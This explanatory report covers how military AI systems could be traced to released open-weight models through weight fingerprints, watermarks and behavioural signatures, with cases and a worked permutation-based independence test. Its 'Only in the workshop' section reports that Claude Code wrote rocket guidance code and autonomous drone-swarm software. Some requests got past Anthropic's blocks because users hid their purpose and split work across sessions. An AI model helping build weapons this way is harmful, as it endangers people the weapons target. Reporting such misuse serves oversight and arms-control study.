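# Tracing military AI systems back to the released models they were built from

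## What does it mean to trace a weapon to a source model?

Model attribution means establishing which existing AI model another model came from. So far people have used it mostly to settle ownership disputes, in which someone publishes a language model as their own, someone else suspects a copy, and a comparison of the two shows whether one descends from the other. The same comparison could in principle help with arms control. Armed forces can download a civilian model for free and retrain it, and the result may keep enough of the original for an outsider to recognise the source. It is harder to determine how much of the original remains and what a match would prove about a government. Almost all the evidence comes from commercial language models, and nobody seems to have published a test on a real weapon.

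### From a public file to a weapon

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. They are stored in ordinary files. When the city of Rio de Janeiro released a model in June 2026, its 397 billion weights filled about 807 gigabytes in 97 files, according to Exame's *Prefeitura do Rio lança IA própria e supera modelos abertos* (2026). Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model. Users run it on hardware they supply, so the developer sees very little of what they do with it, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. The developer of a closed model runs it on its own machines, where it can watch for misuse and ban the customers responsible.

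A developer also cannot undo a release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that users were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but it has no reliable way to reach the copies users have already downloaded.

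Suppose a company publishes Linnet, a model with 8 billion weights that answers questions about photographs. Crop surveyors adopt it, and a defence contractor downloads it to build a drone that can spot armoured vehicles.

The contractor begins with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset, in this case several thousand labelled aerial photographs. Fine-tuning starts from Linnet's weights and adjusts them for the new task, since most of what Linnet learned about roads, shadows and shapes is still useful. The contractor then quantizes the model, which means storing each weight at lower precision. Going from 32 bits per weight to 8 shrinks the model from 32 gigabytes to 8, which a small onboard computer might manage. This sequence is the conversion, and it produces a derivative of Linnet. In *SoK*, a review and benchmark of the field, Shao, Li and colleagues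 (2025) count a model as derived from another if it inherits a substantial part of the other's learned weights.

In distillation, the contractor instead shows Linnet many photographs, records its answers, and trains another model, the student, to imitate them. If the student's weights were random at the start, it may behave much like Linnet, but it isn't a derivative because it contains none of Linnet's weights. If the student started as a copy of another released model, it is a derivative of that model, with some behavior learned from Linnet.

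Linnet's developer could try to prevent all this or try to recognise it afterwards. Prevention includes leaving hazardous material out of the training data and training the model to resist later fine-tuning. Such resistance has a poor record. Casper and colleagues report that the best methods withstand several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when outsiders do the attacking, and that even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Attribution prevents nothing by itself, since the weapon already exists by the time anyone runs a test, so its value depends on how people act on the result. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* makes the usual case for it in computer security, arguing that victims can't punish attackers they can't identify, and that without punishment it is hard to deter the next attack.

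### Three kinds of trace

Two developers who train models separately end up with very different weights, the numbers that make up a model, even if the models do the same job. A derivative starts from its source's weights, and patterns in them tend to survive retraining. Such an inherited pattern is called a weight fingerprint. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compares it to human biometrics and reports that, across more than 110 pairs of open-weight language models, the weights alone were enough to distinguish independently trained models from related ones. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) also tests distillation. In small networks and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, every fine-tuned, pruned or quantized descendant scored higher than every unrelated or distilled model, though the models tested were much smaller than today's.

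A watermark is a mark that the developer plants in a model before release. Linnet's maker might nudge a secret selection of weights into a pattern that only it knows, or train the model to give one odd, fixed answer to one secret picture. Every copy then carries the mark. Nobody can add a watermark to files that the public already has, and there is little sign that developers are adding them before release. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten widely downloaded open-weight models and a handful of image and video generators, and found no mention of provenance techniques, though they note that a developer may use a technique without reporting it.

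Behavioural signatures are patterns in a model's output that nobody put there deliberately. A language model may overuse certain phrases, and Linnet might repeatedly mistake the same sort of hay bale for a truck. Their main advantage is that an investigator can look for them without access to the model's weights. But they are unreliable evidence of which model a system was built from, because distillation passes on a teacher model's patterns without its weights, and the contractor's fine-tuning deliberately changes Linnet's behaviour.

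Researchers use the word "fingerprint" inconsistently. It used to mean only traits that were already in a model, but according to *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025), researchers who planted secret responses began to call those fingerprints too. The survey accepts the wider use and divides fingerprints into "intrinsic" and "invasive". *PREE* (2025), which presents a method for planting marks, also calls this fingerprint editing. Shao and colleagues keep to the older sense and class anything planted as a watermark. The older sense is more useful here because it separates two things that fail in different ways. A watermark depends on what the developer did before release, while an inherited pattern is present even if the developer did nothing to create it.

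### Four questions in one word

Suppose investigators recover the contractor's drone, read the weights, and find a match with Linnet so close that nobody disputes it. They have answered one of the questions that people bundle together as "attribution". A government deciding whom to accuse needs all four:

- Which source model did the drone's model come from?
- Which copy of that source model did the converter start with?
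- Who carried out the conversion?
- On whose authority did they do it?

Everyone who downloads Linnet gets the same public file, so the match can't show whether the copy used was the contractor's, its foreign competitor's or a student's. Download logs would help only a little, since anyone who has the file can pass it on.

If a developer gave a model to only a few recipients, identifying the model narrows the search for whoever leaked it to that short list. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a large language model to Hugging Face under the name Miqu. Xu and colleagues report that the head of the French company Mistral confirmed it was an internal model, supplied for early access, and that an employee of a partner firm had leaked it. Identifying a publicly released model doesn't narrow the search in this way, because anyone could have downloaded it.

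There is a partial exception if the contractor started from a modified version of Linnet, such as one a hobbyist had already fine-tuned to spot livestock from the air. If investigators also have that version, the drone's weights might match it better than they match the original, and far fewer people will have downloaded it. *LineageMark* (2026) proposes that several contributors along a chain of derivation add watermarks, so that a later examiner could tell who worked on a model and when. This is useful for people who want credit for their work, but an arms contractor would be very unlikely to add one.

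Matching a weapon's weights to a source model may not show who did the conversion or for whom. The weights could be identical whether the contractor was filling a ministry's order, building a demonstrator in the hope of a sale, or supplying a militia without telling its own government.

Lin similarly distinguishes between attributing a computer intrusion to a machine, to the person at the keyboard, and to the party ultimately responsible. In his example, a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco is attacked from the computer of an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas, which a man called George has taken over from Greece. George is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group. The head of that group recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence, who complained about some activity at the San Francisco site. Forensic work might lead investigators to George's machine, but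 it can't establish whether the dinner prompted the attack. Lin argues that attribution has to draw on everything available, including informants, intercepted communications, history and geopolitics, and that some uncertainty always remains.

Matching a model helps investigators less than tracing a machine does in Lin's account. The computer in Arkansas is in one house, and its disk may hold a clue to the next link. Copies of Linnet are everywhere, so identifying the model is more like learning a rifle's make than its serial number.

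If a government had claimed that its engineers built the drone's model from scratch, an undisputed match with Linnet would still disprove this.

### What an investigator can reach, and how tests report a result

Everything so far has assumed that investigators can read the drone's weights, which is called white-box access. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and see the outputs, as a customer does with a chatbot. Weight fingerprints need white-box access, but behavioural signatures and watermarks that take the form of a secret response don't. *PREE* argues for planting marks partly because investigators often can't get access to a suspect model's weights.

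Whatever access the tester has to the model, a test usually produces a similarity score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as a match. Raising the threshold lowers both the false-positive rate, which is the share of unrelated models the test wrongly reports as derivatives, and the true-positive rate, which is the share of real derivatives it catches. If a test flags 2 of 100 unrelated models and 45 of 50 real derivatives, its false-positive rate is 2 percent and its true-positive rate is 90 percent.

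The reliability of these figures depends on how many models were tested. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compared 15 published models with 8 candidate parents, which gave 13 true pairs and 107 unrelated ones. It reported no false positives, which is encouraging, but zero out of 107 is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of nearly 3 percent, and that assumes the pairs are independent, which they aren't quite.

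AUC summarizes a test's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen derivative scores above a randomly chosen unrelated model, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Suppose two derivatives score 0.9 and 0.6, and two unrelated models score 0.7 and 0.2. Of the four ways to pair a derivative with an unrelated model, the derivative scores higher in three, so the AUC is 0.75.

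A test with a middling AUC can be useless for accusing anyone. Shao and colleagues ran eight methods on a benchmark of 149 models and variants. The best black-box method by AUC scored 0.712, but at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of unrelated models, it identified only about 23 percent of the derivatives. The best method that read the weights identified 99 percent at the same false-positive rate.

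Some tests report a p-value instead, which is the probability of a match at least this strong if the two models were unrelated. A p-value of 0.001 means that about one unrelated pair in a thousand would match at least this closely by chance. It doesn't mean there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the drone's model is unrelated to Linnet. An investigator who compares the drone's model with a thousand unrelated models should expect about one match this close.

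### From licence disputes to states

These methods were first developed for commercial disputes. Hugging Face lets people name the model they started from, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. Bin Adil and Aamir report that over 60 percent of models there state no parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) lists reasons someone might want to check a model's parent: a customer has paid an outside firm to fine-tune a particular model, a licence carries conditions, or the parent has a security flaw that models built from it will share. In 2024 a team released Llama3-V without properly crediting MiniCPM, the model it was derived from. Xu and colleagues note that the team admitted this and withdrew Llama3-V after public scrutiny.

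The Rio release led to a similar dispute within days. The city had described its model as a further-trained version of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Shanghai laboratory Nex-AGI objected in a post by 00INDEX, *Rio-3.5-Open-397B ≈ 0.6 x Nex-N2_pro + 0.4 x Qwen*, which claimed that the weights were a number-by-number blend of roughly 60 percent Nex's model and 40 percent Qwen. The city then rewrote its page to acknowledge a blend and said that it had uploaded the wrong file (quoted in AkitaOnRails, *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?*, 2026). Gonçalves (2026) reported the admission in *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA* three days after the accusation. These conditions were close to ideal for an investigator, because the city responded and all the files were public, so anybody could redo the arithmetic.

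Disputes over distillation from closed models have gone differently because the accuser holds customer records, which Linnet's developer lacks. When Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude model, it pointed to over 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges (Liu, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, 2026).

When the suspect is a state, most of these advantages disappear. Rio's city government had published its weights, but a defence ministry won't publish the contents of a drone and has every reason to deny or ignore a match. Governments that make accusations may also withhold their evidence. A White House official, Michael Kratsios, announced that the US had "information" that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had distilled an Anthropic model. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes a commentator who doubted that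 the dates fitted and said he would wait for the evidence, if the government ever published it.

In *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, a joint report by Chinese and European lawyers, Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025) distinguish technical attribution (the forensic facts) from political attribution (a public accusation) and legal attribution (treating conduct as the state's own). Forensic facts inform the legal finding but don't establish it, and an accusation alone gives no legal ground for countermeasures.

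Under these rules, whether the engineers' work on the drone counts as the state's depends on who they were. If they served in the army and acted in an official capacity, it counts even if they exceeded their orders. If they worked for a private contractor, the accuser would typically have to show that domestic law gave the firm governmental authority, or that the firm acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. To prove control, the accuser would have to meet the standard of "effective control" that the International Court of Justice set in *Nicaragua v. United States* in 1986. Contracts, payments and orders could be enough to meet it, but a comparison of model weights could not. Even if the work counts as the state's, the state must also have breached an obligation. Linnet's licence may forbid military use, but that is a promise to a company, and converting the model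 wrongs another state only if a treaty or some other rule of international law prohibits it.

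## What would investigators have in hand?

The Linnet example was an easy case because investigators recovered the drone and could read its model's weights. In practice they may have a burnt circuit board, some intercepted messages or a video of the strike. Sometimes even a complete weapon would be no use to them, because the civilian model was used to help make the weapon but was never installed in it.

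A model can run on a weapon or on a server that soldiers consult, or engineers can use it to write the weapon's software. There are documented cases of all three, and they came to light without the need for model fingerprinting.

### On the weapon

Scaleout Systems is a Swedish start-up that makes software for running AI on drones. In a February post, it described an "arctic strike demonstration" at Karlskoga in Sweden, flown in snow at −18 °C. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the drone ran YOLOv8 Nano on a Jetson Orin Nano. YOLOv8 Nano is a small model that finds and labels objects in images, and the Jetson Orin Nano is a small Nvidia computer that hobbyists can buy. Scaleout claimed the drone processed 30 frames a second while flying at about 20 metres a second.

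In a separate demonstration with the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors, a drone searched for about 200 seconds and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as its most important target. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive. All the processing happened on board and the mission needed no radio contact, though a pilot stood by to take over. Tom's Hardware doesn't say which model the drone used, and notes that neither test amounts to a purchase or combat use.

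A weapon like this is an investigator's best case, because a drone that recognises targets without a radio link has to carry the weights in its own storage. But the name "YOLOv8 Nano" is ambiguous. It refers both to a design (the arrangement of layers that the weights fill) and to a set of trained weights that anyone can download. Scaleout's model is a derivative if Scaleout fine-tuned the downloaded weights, but not if it trained the same design from scratch. Investigators would have to compare the model's weights with the downloadable ones to tell which it did. The Nano version has only about 3 million weights, far fewer than the language models on which researchers have mostly tested such comparisons.

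The weights in a recovered drone may also have changed since it left the factory, so two drones that started with identical weights might no longer match exactly. Scaleout uses federated learning, in which devices train locally and share the resulting updates. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a system called Mushtra-E, developed by the Russian drone maker Kronshtadt. It automates the retraining of a drone's vision model on images from the user's own aircraft, and has a version for units in the field.

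### On a server

A language model that helps officers read reports needs more computing power than a small drone usually carries, so it would normally run on a server. A model with 13 billion weights takes up 26 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight.

ChatBIT is a model of that size. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes how researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences built it from Llama 13B, which Meta had released. They adapted it for conversation about military subjects and for gathering intelligence from public sources. In their tests it beat Vicuna-13B, also built from Llama 13B, on BLEU and ROUGE, two scores that researchers normally use to grade translations and summaries. When they asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described the lab's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna gave a wrong answer.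 The researchers argued that ChatBIT was ready for use in situational analysis and operational support, but Cheung describes demonstrations, not a system that a command post had adopted.

Outsiders know that ChatBIT was built from Llama because the researchers named the model in a paper they published in March 2024, even though Llama's licence forbade military use. The exact version is slightly unclear. Cheung says that ChatBIT was based on Llama 2, but also that Meta introduced that model in February 2023, which fits the first Llama. Comparing the weights would probably settle this, if anyone outside the academy had them.

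Other Chinese arms researchers have also named the source model in their own publications. A team at the aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar in a simulation, and reported that reward scores rose by about 25 to 31 percent. Researchers at NORINCO, which makes weapons for land forces, explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report on misuse of its Claude models, describes a harder case for investigators. One user, whom the company linked to Chinese research institutions including the Academy of Military Sciences, built software that ranked an opponent's radars, missile sites and command posts in the order they should be suppressed. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The user also ran a second model on an internal network and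 connected the software to it. Anthropic doesn't name this model. It may well be derived from an open-weight model, since few organisations train their own from scratch, but its weights are on a private machine and outsiders can't query it. To examine it, investigators would need an insider, an intrusion, a captured server or an agreement allowing inspections.

### Only in the workshop

The same report describes a group in northern Yemen that was developing a guided rocket and two kinds of longer-range missile. The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs software, in place of human programmers. Claude helped adapt an open-source autopilot to a flight computer comparable to a phone's, wrote the code that estimated the rocket's position and controlled its flight, and ran simulations. The group managed several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, one doing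 research and one reviewing the code. Anthropic blocked many of the requests, but some got through, partly because the group hid its purpose and split the work across sessions.

The group then test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group was back asking Claude why.

Anyone who had recovered that rocket intact would have found a flight computer, an autopilot that anyone can download, and some control code. A weight fingerprint would have had nothing to match, because Claude ran only on remote servers and none of its weights were on the rocket. The style of the code might suggest that a language model wrote it, but compiling code for a flight computer normally strips out the comments and most of the names, where a writer's habits are easiest to see.

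In the report's Russian case, a small team set out to build a swarm of explosive drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. Claude wrote the core software, including the code that let the drones coordinate if some failed. The drones themselves were to carry a small language model that would decide whether to attack, observe or return to base, and a vision model that the team trained on Ukrainian combat footage to sort targets into "enemy" and "friendly". The team had loaded low-level code onto real circuit boards, although Anthropic doesn't report a working swarm. Investigators who recovered one of these drones might have two models to test against released ones, but no trace of Claude.

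### How these cases came to light

Scaleout advertised its own work, the Chinese researchers published a paper, and Anthropic watched its customers' accounts. Sources like these take less work than a forensic comparison and can reveal more. The Russian accounts, for instance, gave Anthropic information that it couldn't have got from the drones' weights. Anthropic judged that the team were probably freelancers with ties to a regional university and not a state body. The team claimed Ministry of Defence funding, which Anthropic couldn't verify.

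Soldiers' remarks can also expose a link. An operator of the Lancet, a Russian attack drone, told an interviewer that during the final approach he can switch on a feature called "Ira", which takes over the guidance. CSIS searched for the name and found IRRA, software that the Lancet's maker, ZALA Aero, puts in civilian drones to spot fires and faults in energy infrastructure. CSIS concluded that the military and civilian drones use the same software. That is plausible, but it rests on one interview and a similar name, and even shared software could run differently trained models. Investigators could check such a claim by comparing the models' weights.

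All these routes have gaps. A team that wants to hide its source model can leave the name out of its paper or publish no paper. Account monitoring works only while the developer runs the model. If the Yemeni group had used an open-weight coding model on its own machines, there would have been no accounts to monitor and no weights in the rocket to fingerprint, so both methods would have missed it. Fingerprinting is useful in a narrower set of cases, where someone conceals a model's origin but investigators can still access the model. Most of the relevant experience so far comes from the war in Ukraine.

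### What has come out of drones in Ukraine

Ukrainian specialists regularly dismantle Russian weapons and publish what they find. Since 2025 they have repeatedly found Jetson Orin computers. One was in a Shahed drone that Ukrainian forces shot down in June 2025, which also carried an infrared camera (Khrystoforov, 2025, *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*). Others were in the V2U, a small attack drone that can search for targets by itself.

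The published findings are mostly lists of parts. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* summarises one from Ukraine's Defence Intelligence, which covers the Chinese motor, the Japanese light sensor, the Jetson and the computer built around it, and a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian phone company. The list doesn't include the model that recognises targets. In June 2025, Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* still described the company behind the system as unknown, although specialists had recovered and inspected several of the drones.

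A Jetson by itself proves little, since it is a general-purpose computer that can run almost any software. Levytska (2026) reports in *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* that when Defence Intelligence found one in the S-71, a new cruise missile, it wrote only that the part "may indicate" that Russia was putting AI in the missile. The Insider adds that, according to markings on the board, it was made in March 2025, after sweeping export restrictions took effect. The date is useful for tracing smugglers, but it doesn't identify an AI model.

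Even when AI steers a drone, investigators may find little to trace. According to CSIS, the operator of a mass-produced Molniya, a cheap foam and plywood drone, picks a target, and the onboard computer follows a moving shape that stands out from its background, without identifying the shape. Software can do that without a trained model, in which case there is no source model to find. Such drones are not rare, as Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one Molniya type in September 2025 alone.

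The most detailed public account of what investigators have read from a drone's storage concerns some experimental Molniyas. One of them crashed near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026 and killed three people. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that the drone's Jetson was not encrypted. Officials could see the terrain images the drone used to match landmarks and stay on course. They also examined code they said showed which kinds of target its makers had trained it to attack, such as propane tanks.

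If that is right, the weights were presumably in the same storage, because the drone couldn't have recognised a tank without them. But Kramer doesn't mention anyone publishing the weights or comparing them with a released model. A list of target types shows what the converters wanted the model to do, but not which model they started from. Ukraine may prefer to keep the weights private, since anyone who has them can work out which decoys would fool the drone.

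Independent confirmation covers only the hardware. Officials showed reporters two drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers inside were its own. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the article. Other evidence that these drones chose their own targets is indirect. They had no antennas, and the group of about six that flew that day sent no radio signals. The public has only the word of officials on one side of the war about what the storage contained.

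After a match, Linnet's developer could give a reply like Nvidia's. Nvidia recognised its product, said it doesn't sell the product in Russia, and noted that resellers offer it widely. According to The Insider, the company also said it can't track each device after sale.

Investigators at least have the name of the V2U's model design. CSIS says that the V2U "reportedly" runs a trained YOLOv5 network, an older relative of the model Scaleout used. It also says that analysis of recovered software suggests Russia is working on a cargo version, so somebody has read at least part of the software. As with Scaleout's drone, investigators can't tell from the name whether the engineers began with the published weights. Whoever holds the recovered software may also have the V2U's weights, and the published YOLOv5 weights are free to download, so comparing the two might not be difficult. It's frustrating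 that nobody seems to have published a comparison.

### Damage, encryption and silence

An attack drone that works as intended destroys or badly damages its own computer, so investigators learn mostly from drones that fail. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes one that Ukrainian jamming brought down before it had locked on to a target, leaving it fit to examine. Jamming the control link won't bring down many V2U drones, because the newer ones have no link. Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication* cites Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio, who knew of at least three without a modem. Some of these drones fail to explode, however, and several of the AI-guided drones from Zaporizhzhia stayed largely intact.

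A recovered drone may also never reach a laboratory. *Drone tech August* (Events in Ukraine, 2025) quotes Beskrestnov complaining that soldiers were selling captured equipment, so new Russian technology didn't reach him for study. A drone that did reach a laboratory after a private sale would be poor evidence, because nobody could vouch for what had happened to its files.

Officials could read the Zaporizhzhia computer because nobody had encrypted it, and now that this is public, its makers have a reason to encrypt the next one. Suppose the contractor had encrypted the drone built on Linnet. Because the drone flies without an operator, it would have to carry the means to unlock its own storage when it starts. A well-equipped laboratory might extract the key. If it can't, and the computer still works, investigators could let it start normally, feed it test pictures in place of the camera's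 view and record how it reacts.

That would be black-box access, but with less informative output than usual. Somebody testing an ordinary vision model gets labels and confidence scores. The drone might produce only steering commands, so investigators would have to guess from a left turn what the model had detected. If the memory chips are broken, neither approach works.

Without a device, investigators might still intercept what a model sends. ZALA Aero's IRRA, for example, marks objects in the video and transmits alerts with coordinates to a ground station. Someone who intercepted and decrypted that traffic would see real outputs but couldn't choose the inputs. If Linnet's maker had trained it to give an odd answer to one secret picture, that picture would never appear in the drone's video. Investigators might notice that Linnet mistakes hay bales for trucks, but only if the drone flew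 over one.

Footage of a strike reveals even less. ZALA Aero has credited Lancets with hitting fast-moving Ukrainian naval drones, which might suggest AI guided the final approach. CSIS asked Ukrainian specialists about the footage, and they thought the flight path looked more like a human operator's. If experts can disagree about whether software was steering, video will not show which model the software came from.

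The table lists the traces investigators could look for in each situation, assuming the weapon uses a trained model. It does not show whether those traces would survive conversion.

| What investigators have | Weight fingerprint | Watermark | Behavioural signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable weights, from unencrypted storage or a copied server | Yes | Yes, whether it is in the weights or a secret response, since investigators can also run the model | Yes |
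| A locked device that still runs | No, unless they extract the key | A secret response only, if they can feed in the right input and see the answer | Limited, because the device may output only steering commands |
| Live query access, such as an account on a military server | No | A secret response only | Yes, with inputs of their choice |
| Intercepted output | No | Only a mark that appears in ordinary output | Weak, because they can't choose the inputs |
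| An observed flight or strike | No | No | Almost none, since it may be unclear whether a model was in control |

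## How do the weights reveal descent?

Suppose investigators have copied the weights out of the contractor's drone and can compare them with Linnet's number by number. Hardly any will be identical, because fine-tuning changed most of them slightly and quantization then rounded them all. But a model that somebody else trained separately to the same design would also differ from Linnet almost everywhere. Investigators can tell the two cases apart by looking for traces of the random numbers Linnet's weights were set to before training.

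### What a random start leaves behind

A model contains many small parts called hidden units. Each one multiplies its inputs by a list of weights, adds up the results and passes on a signal. Before training, a developer sets the weights to random numbers, because units that started out identical would all learn the same thing. Llama 3.1-8B, one of Meta's language models, has 32 layers with 14,336 hidden units each, and each unit's list contains 4,096 weights.

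A common way to compare two such lists is cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Two random lists of 4,096 numbers almost always score within 0.05 of zero.

Training changes a model's weights a great deal, but it doesn't make separately trained models use the same units for the same jobs. Suppose Linnet's unit 812 learns to respond to the edges of roofs. A rival model may learn to detect roofs too, but it might use unit 3,407 or a dozen units together. The contractor's copy will most likely still use unit 812, because fine-tuning starts with a unit that already works, uses far less data than the original training, and normally proceeds in small steps to preserve the model's existing abilities.

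In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) lined up the weights of pairs of language models position by position and measured their cosine similarity. It averaged 0.906 across 84 related pairs and 0.034 across 588 unrelated pairs.

An average like this is reassuring, but seven of the related pairs scored below 0.5. It's also unclear how an investigator should interpret a score of 0.3 without knowing how often unrelated models score that high.

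### A test based on the order of the units

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to calculate this without training more models. The test tries to reject the null hypothesis that the two models' weights are independent. They are independent if each model started from its own random numbers, even if both trained on the same data or one was distilled from the other.

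The test works because the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. If two units send 2 and 3 to the next stage, that stage receives 2 + 3. If someone swaps the units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, it receives 3 + 2, so the file changes but the model behaves exactly as before.

Training doesn't make any order more likely either. The random starting numbers are equally likely to come in any order, and standard training methods treat all units alike, so shuffling the units before training gives the same result as shuffling them afterwards. Linnet's units were therefore equally likely to end up in any order. An unrelated model can match that order only by chance, and the probability is easy to calculate.

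The most direct approach is to shuffle Linnet's units 99 times and measure how close each shuffled copy is to the drone's model. If the real Linnet is closer than all 99 copies, the p-value is 1 in 100. But a p-value of one in a million would require about a million shuffles of a model with billions of weights, so Zhu and colleagues devised a shortcut.

For example, if a layer had only five units, the investigator would first compute the cosine similarity between each of Linnet's five units and each of the suspect model's five, which gives 25 numbers. They would then pair each of Linnet's units with a different one of the suspect's, choosing the pairs that make the total similarity as high as possible. The table shows possible results for the drone's model and for an unrelated one.

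| Unit in Linnet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its partner in the drone's model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Its partner in an unrelated model | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Units in the unrelated model get partners too, since the procedure always produces a full set of pairs. What matters is whether the partners come in the original order. The investigator measures this with Spearman's rank correlation:

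r = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in position) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of units, so the bottom of the fraction is 5 × 24 = 120. The drone's model has no differences in position, so r = 1. For the unrelated model, the differences are 2, 3, 2, 0 and 3. Their squares add up to 26, so r = −0.3.

Five units can come in 120 orders, and only one is perfect, so the p-value for the drone's model is 1/120, or about 0.008. If two neighbouring units had swapped places, r would be 0.9. Four orders have a swap like that, so five orders, including the perfect one, do at least that well, and the p-value would be 5/120, or about 0.04. About three quarters of all orders do at least as well as the unrelated model's.

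Somebody can reorder the units in one layer of a model without touching the other layers, so each layer supplies a separate piece of evidence. Fisher's method combines this evidence by multiplying the layers' p-values together and calculating how often unrelated models would produce a product that small. Without the second step, the small product would make any model look descended from the released one. For example, 32 layers with a p-value of 0.5 each multiply to about 2 in 10 billion, but unrelated models would produce a product that small about 97 percent of the time.

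For two layers whose p-values multiply to q, Fisher's formula gives a combined p-value of q × (1 − ln q). If both of the drone's toy layers match perfectly, q is 1/14,400 and the combined p-value is about 0.0007. This is overcautious, because the true chance of two perfect matches is 1 in 14,400, or about 0.00007. The formula is exact only when p-values can take any value between 0 and 1, and a layer with five units allows only a few. With thousands of units, the difference hardly matters.

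A real layer of 14,336 units has too many possible orderings to list, so Zhu and colleagues convert r to a p-value with a standard formula based on the t-distribution. With that many units, even a weak correlation of 0.1 would arise by chance less than once in 10³⁰ tries.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the p-values are exact using assumptions about only one of the two models. Linnet's developer knows whether they hold for Linnet because it trained the model, and it doesn't have to trust anything the contractor says about the drone. If the contractor used an unusual training method, the test might miss a real descendant, but it wouldn't produce false positives more often than the p-value allows. The assumptions would fail if, for example, Linnet's developer had trained units at different speeds according to their position, which would be unusual.

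### Results on real models

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 public models with the design of Llama-7B, which make 210 pairs, 69 of them related. They ran the test on the units' incoming weights and again on their activations, the signals they produce when the model reads random text. Both versions identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, which is about the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic can hold. Coincidence is so unlikely at that level that mixed-up files are a bigger concern.

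Unrelated pairs produced scattered values, as one would expect from chance. Meta made both the first Llama and Llama 2, with the same design at this size, but the test on their incoming weights gave 0.60, as it should for models with separate random starts.

One of the difficult cases among the 69 related pairs is Llemma, a mathematics model that descends from Llama 2 by way of a coding model, with 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of further training. That is 37.5 percent as much training as Llama 2 had, and far more than a contractor would need to teach a model about tanks. Llemma's match with Llama 2 was still as strong as the computer could record.

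The slower version with 99 shuffles also gave every related pair its lowest possible p-value, 0.01. It used the plain distance between two models' weights, which earlier researchers had dismissed because some related models are further apart than some unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues suspect that comparing each distance with those of shuffled copies puts the distances on a common scale. Comparing the models' outputs failed, because the coding model's output differed more from Llama 2's than the outputs of two unrelated models differed from each other.

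The team then tested Miqu-70B, the leaked Mistral model. Its p-value against Llama 2-70B was again below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, while two other models of the same design scored 0.57 and 0.54 against Llama 2. So Mistral's model was derived from one that Meta had released. This is about as close as the published evidence comes to the drone case, since outsiders could identify the model's source from weights that Mistral hadn't released.

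The test shows only that the two models share an origin. It would give the same result if Llama 2 descended from Miqu, or if both came from a third model, so the investigator has to rule these out by other means, such as release dates. Likewise, if Linnet's developer had started from an older public model, the drone's contractor might have used that model instead of Linnet.

For arms control, the worst mistake would be to accuse a ministry of building on a released model when it had trained its own on public data. Zhu and colleagues tested a similar case by training two OLMo models, an open design with 7 billion weights, on the same data. Only the random starting weights and the order of the data differed. They compared the two after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens, and the exact test gave p-values between 0.12 and 0.82, with no false match. Eighteen billion tokens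 is under 1 percent of Llama 2's training, but the proof for the exact test covers training of any length, and the experiment only confirms it.

SeedPrints, a method published in 2025, looks even more directly for traces of a model's random starting weights. The paper reports that an untrained language model is already biased toward some tokens, and that this bias depends on the starting weights and remains detectable throughout training.

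### If the converter shuffles the units

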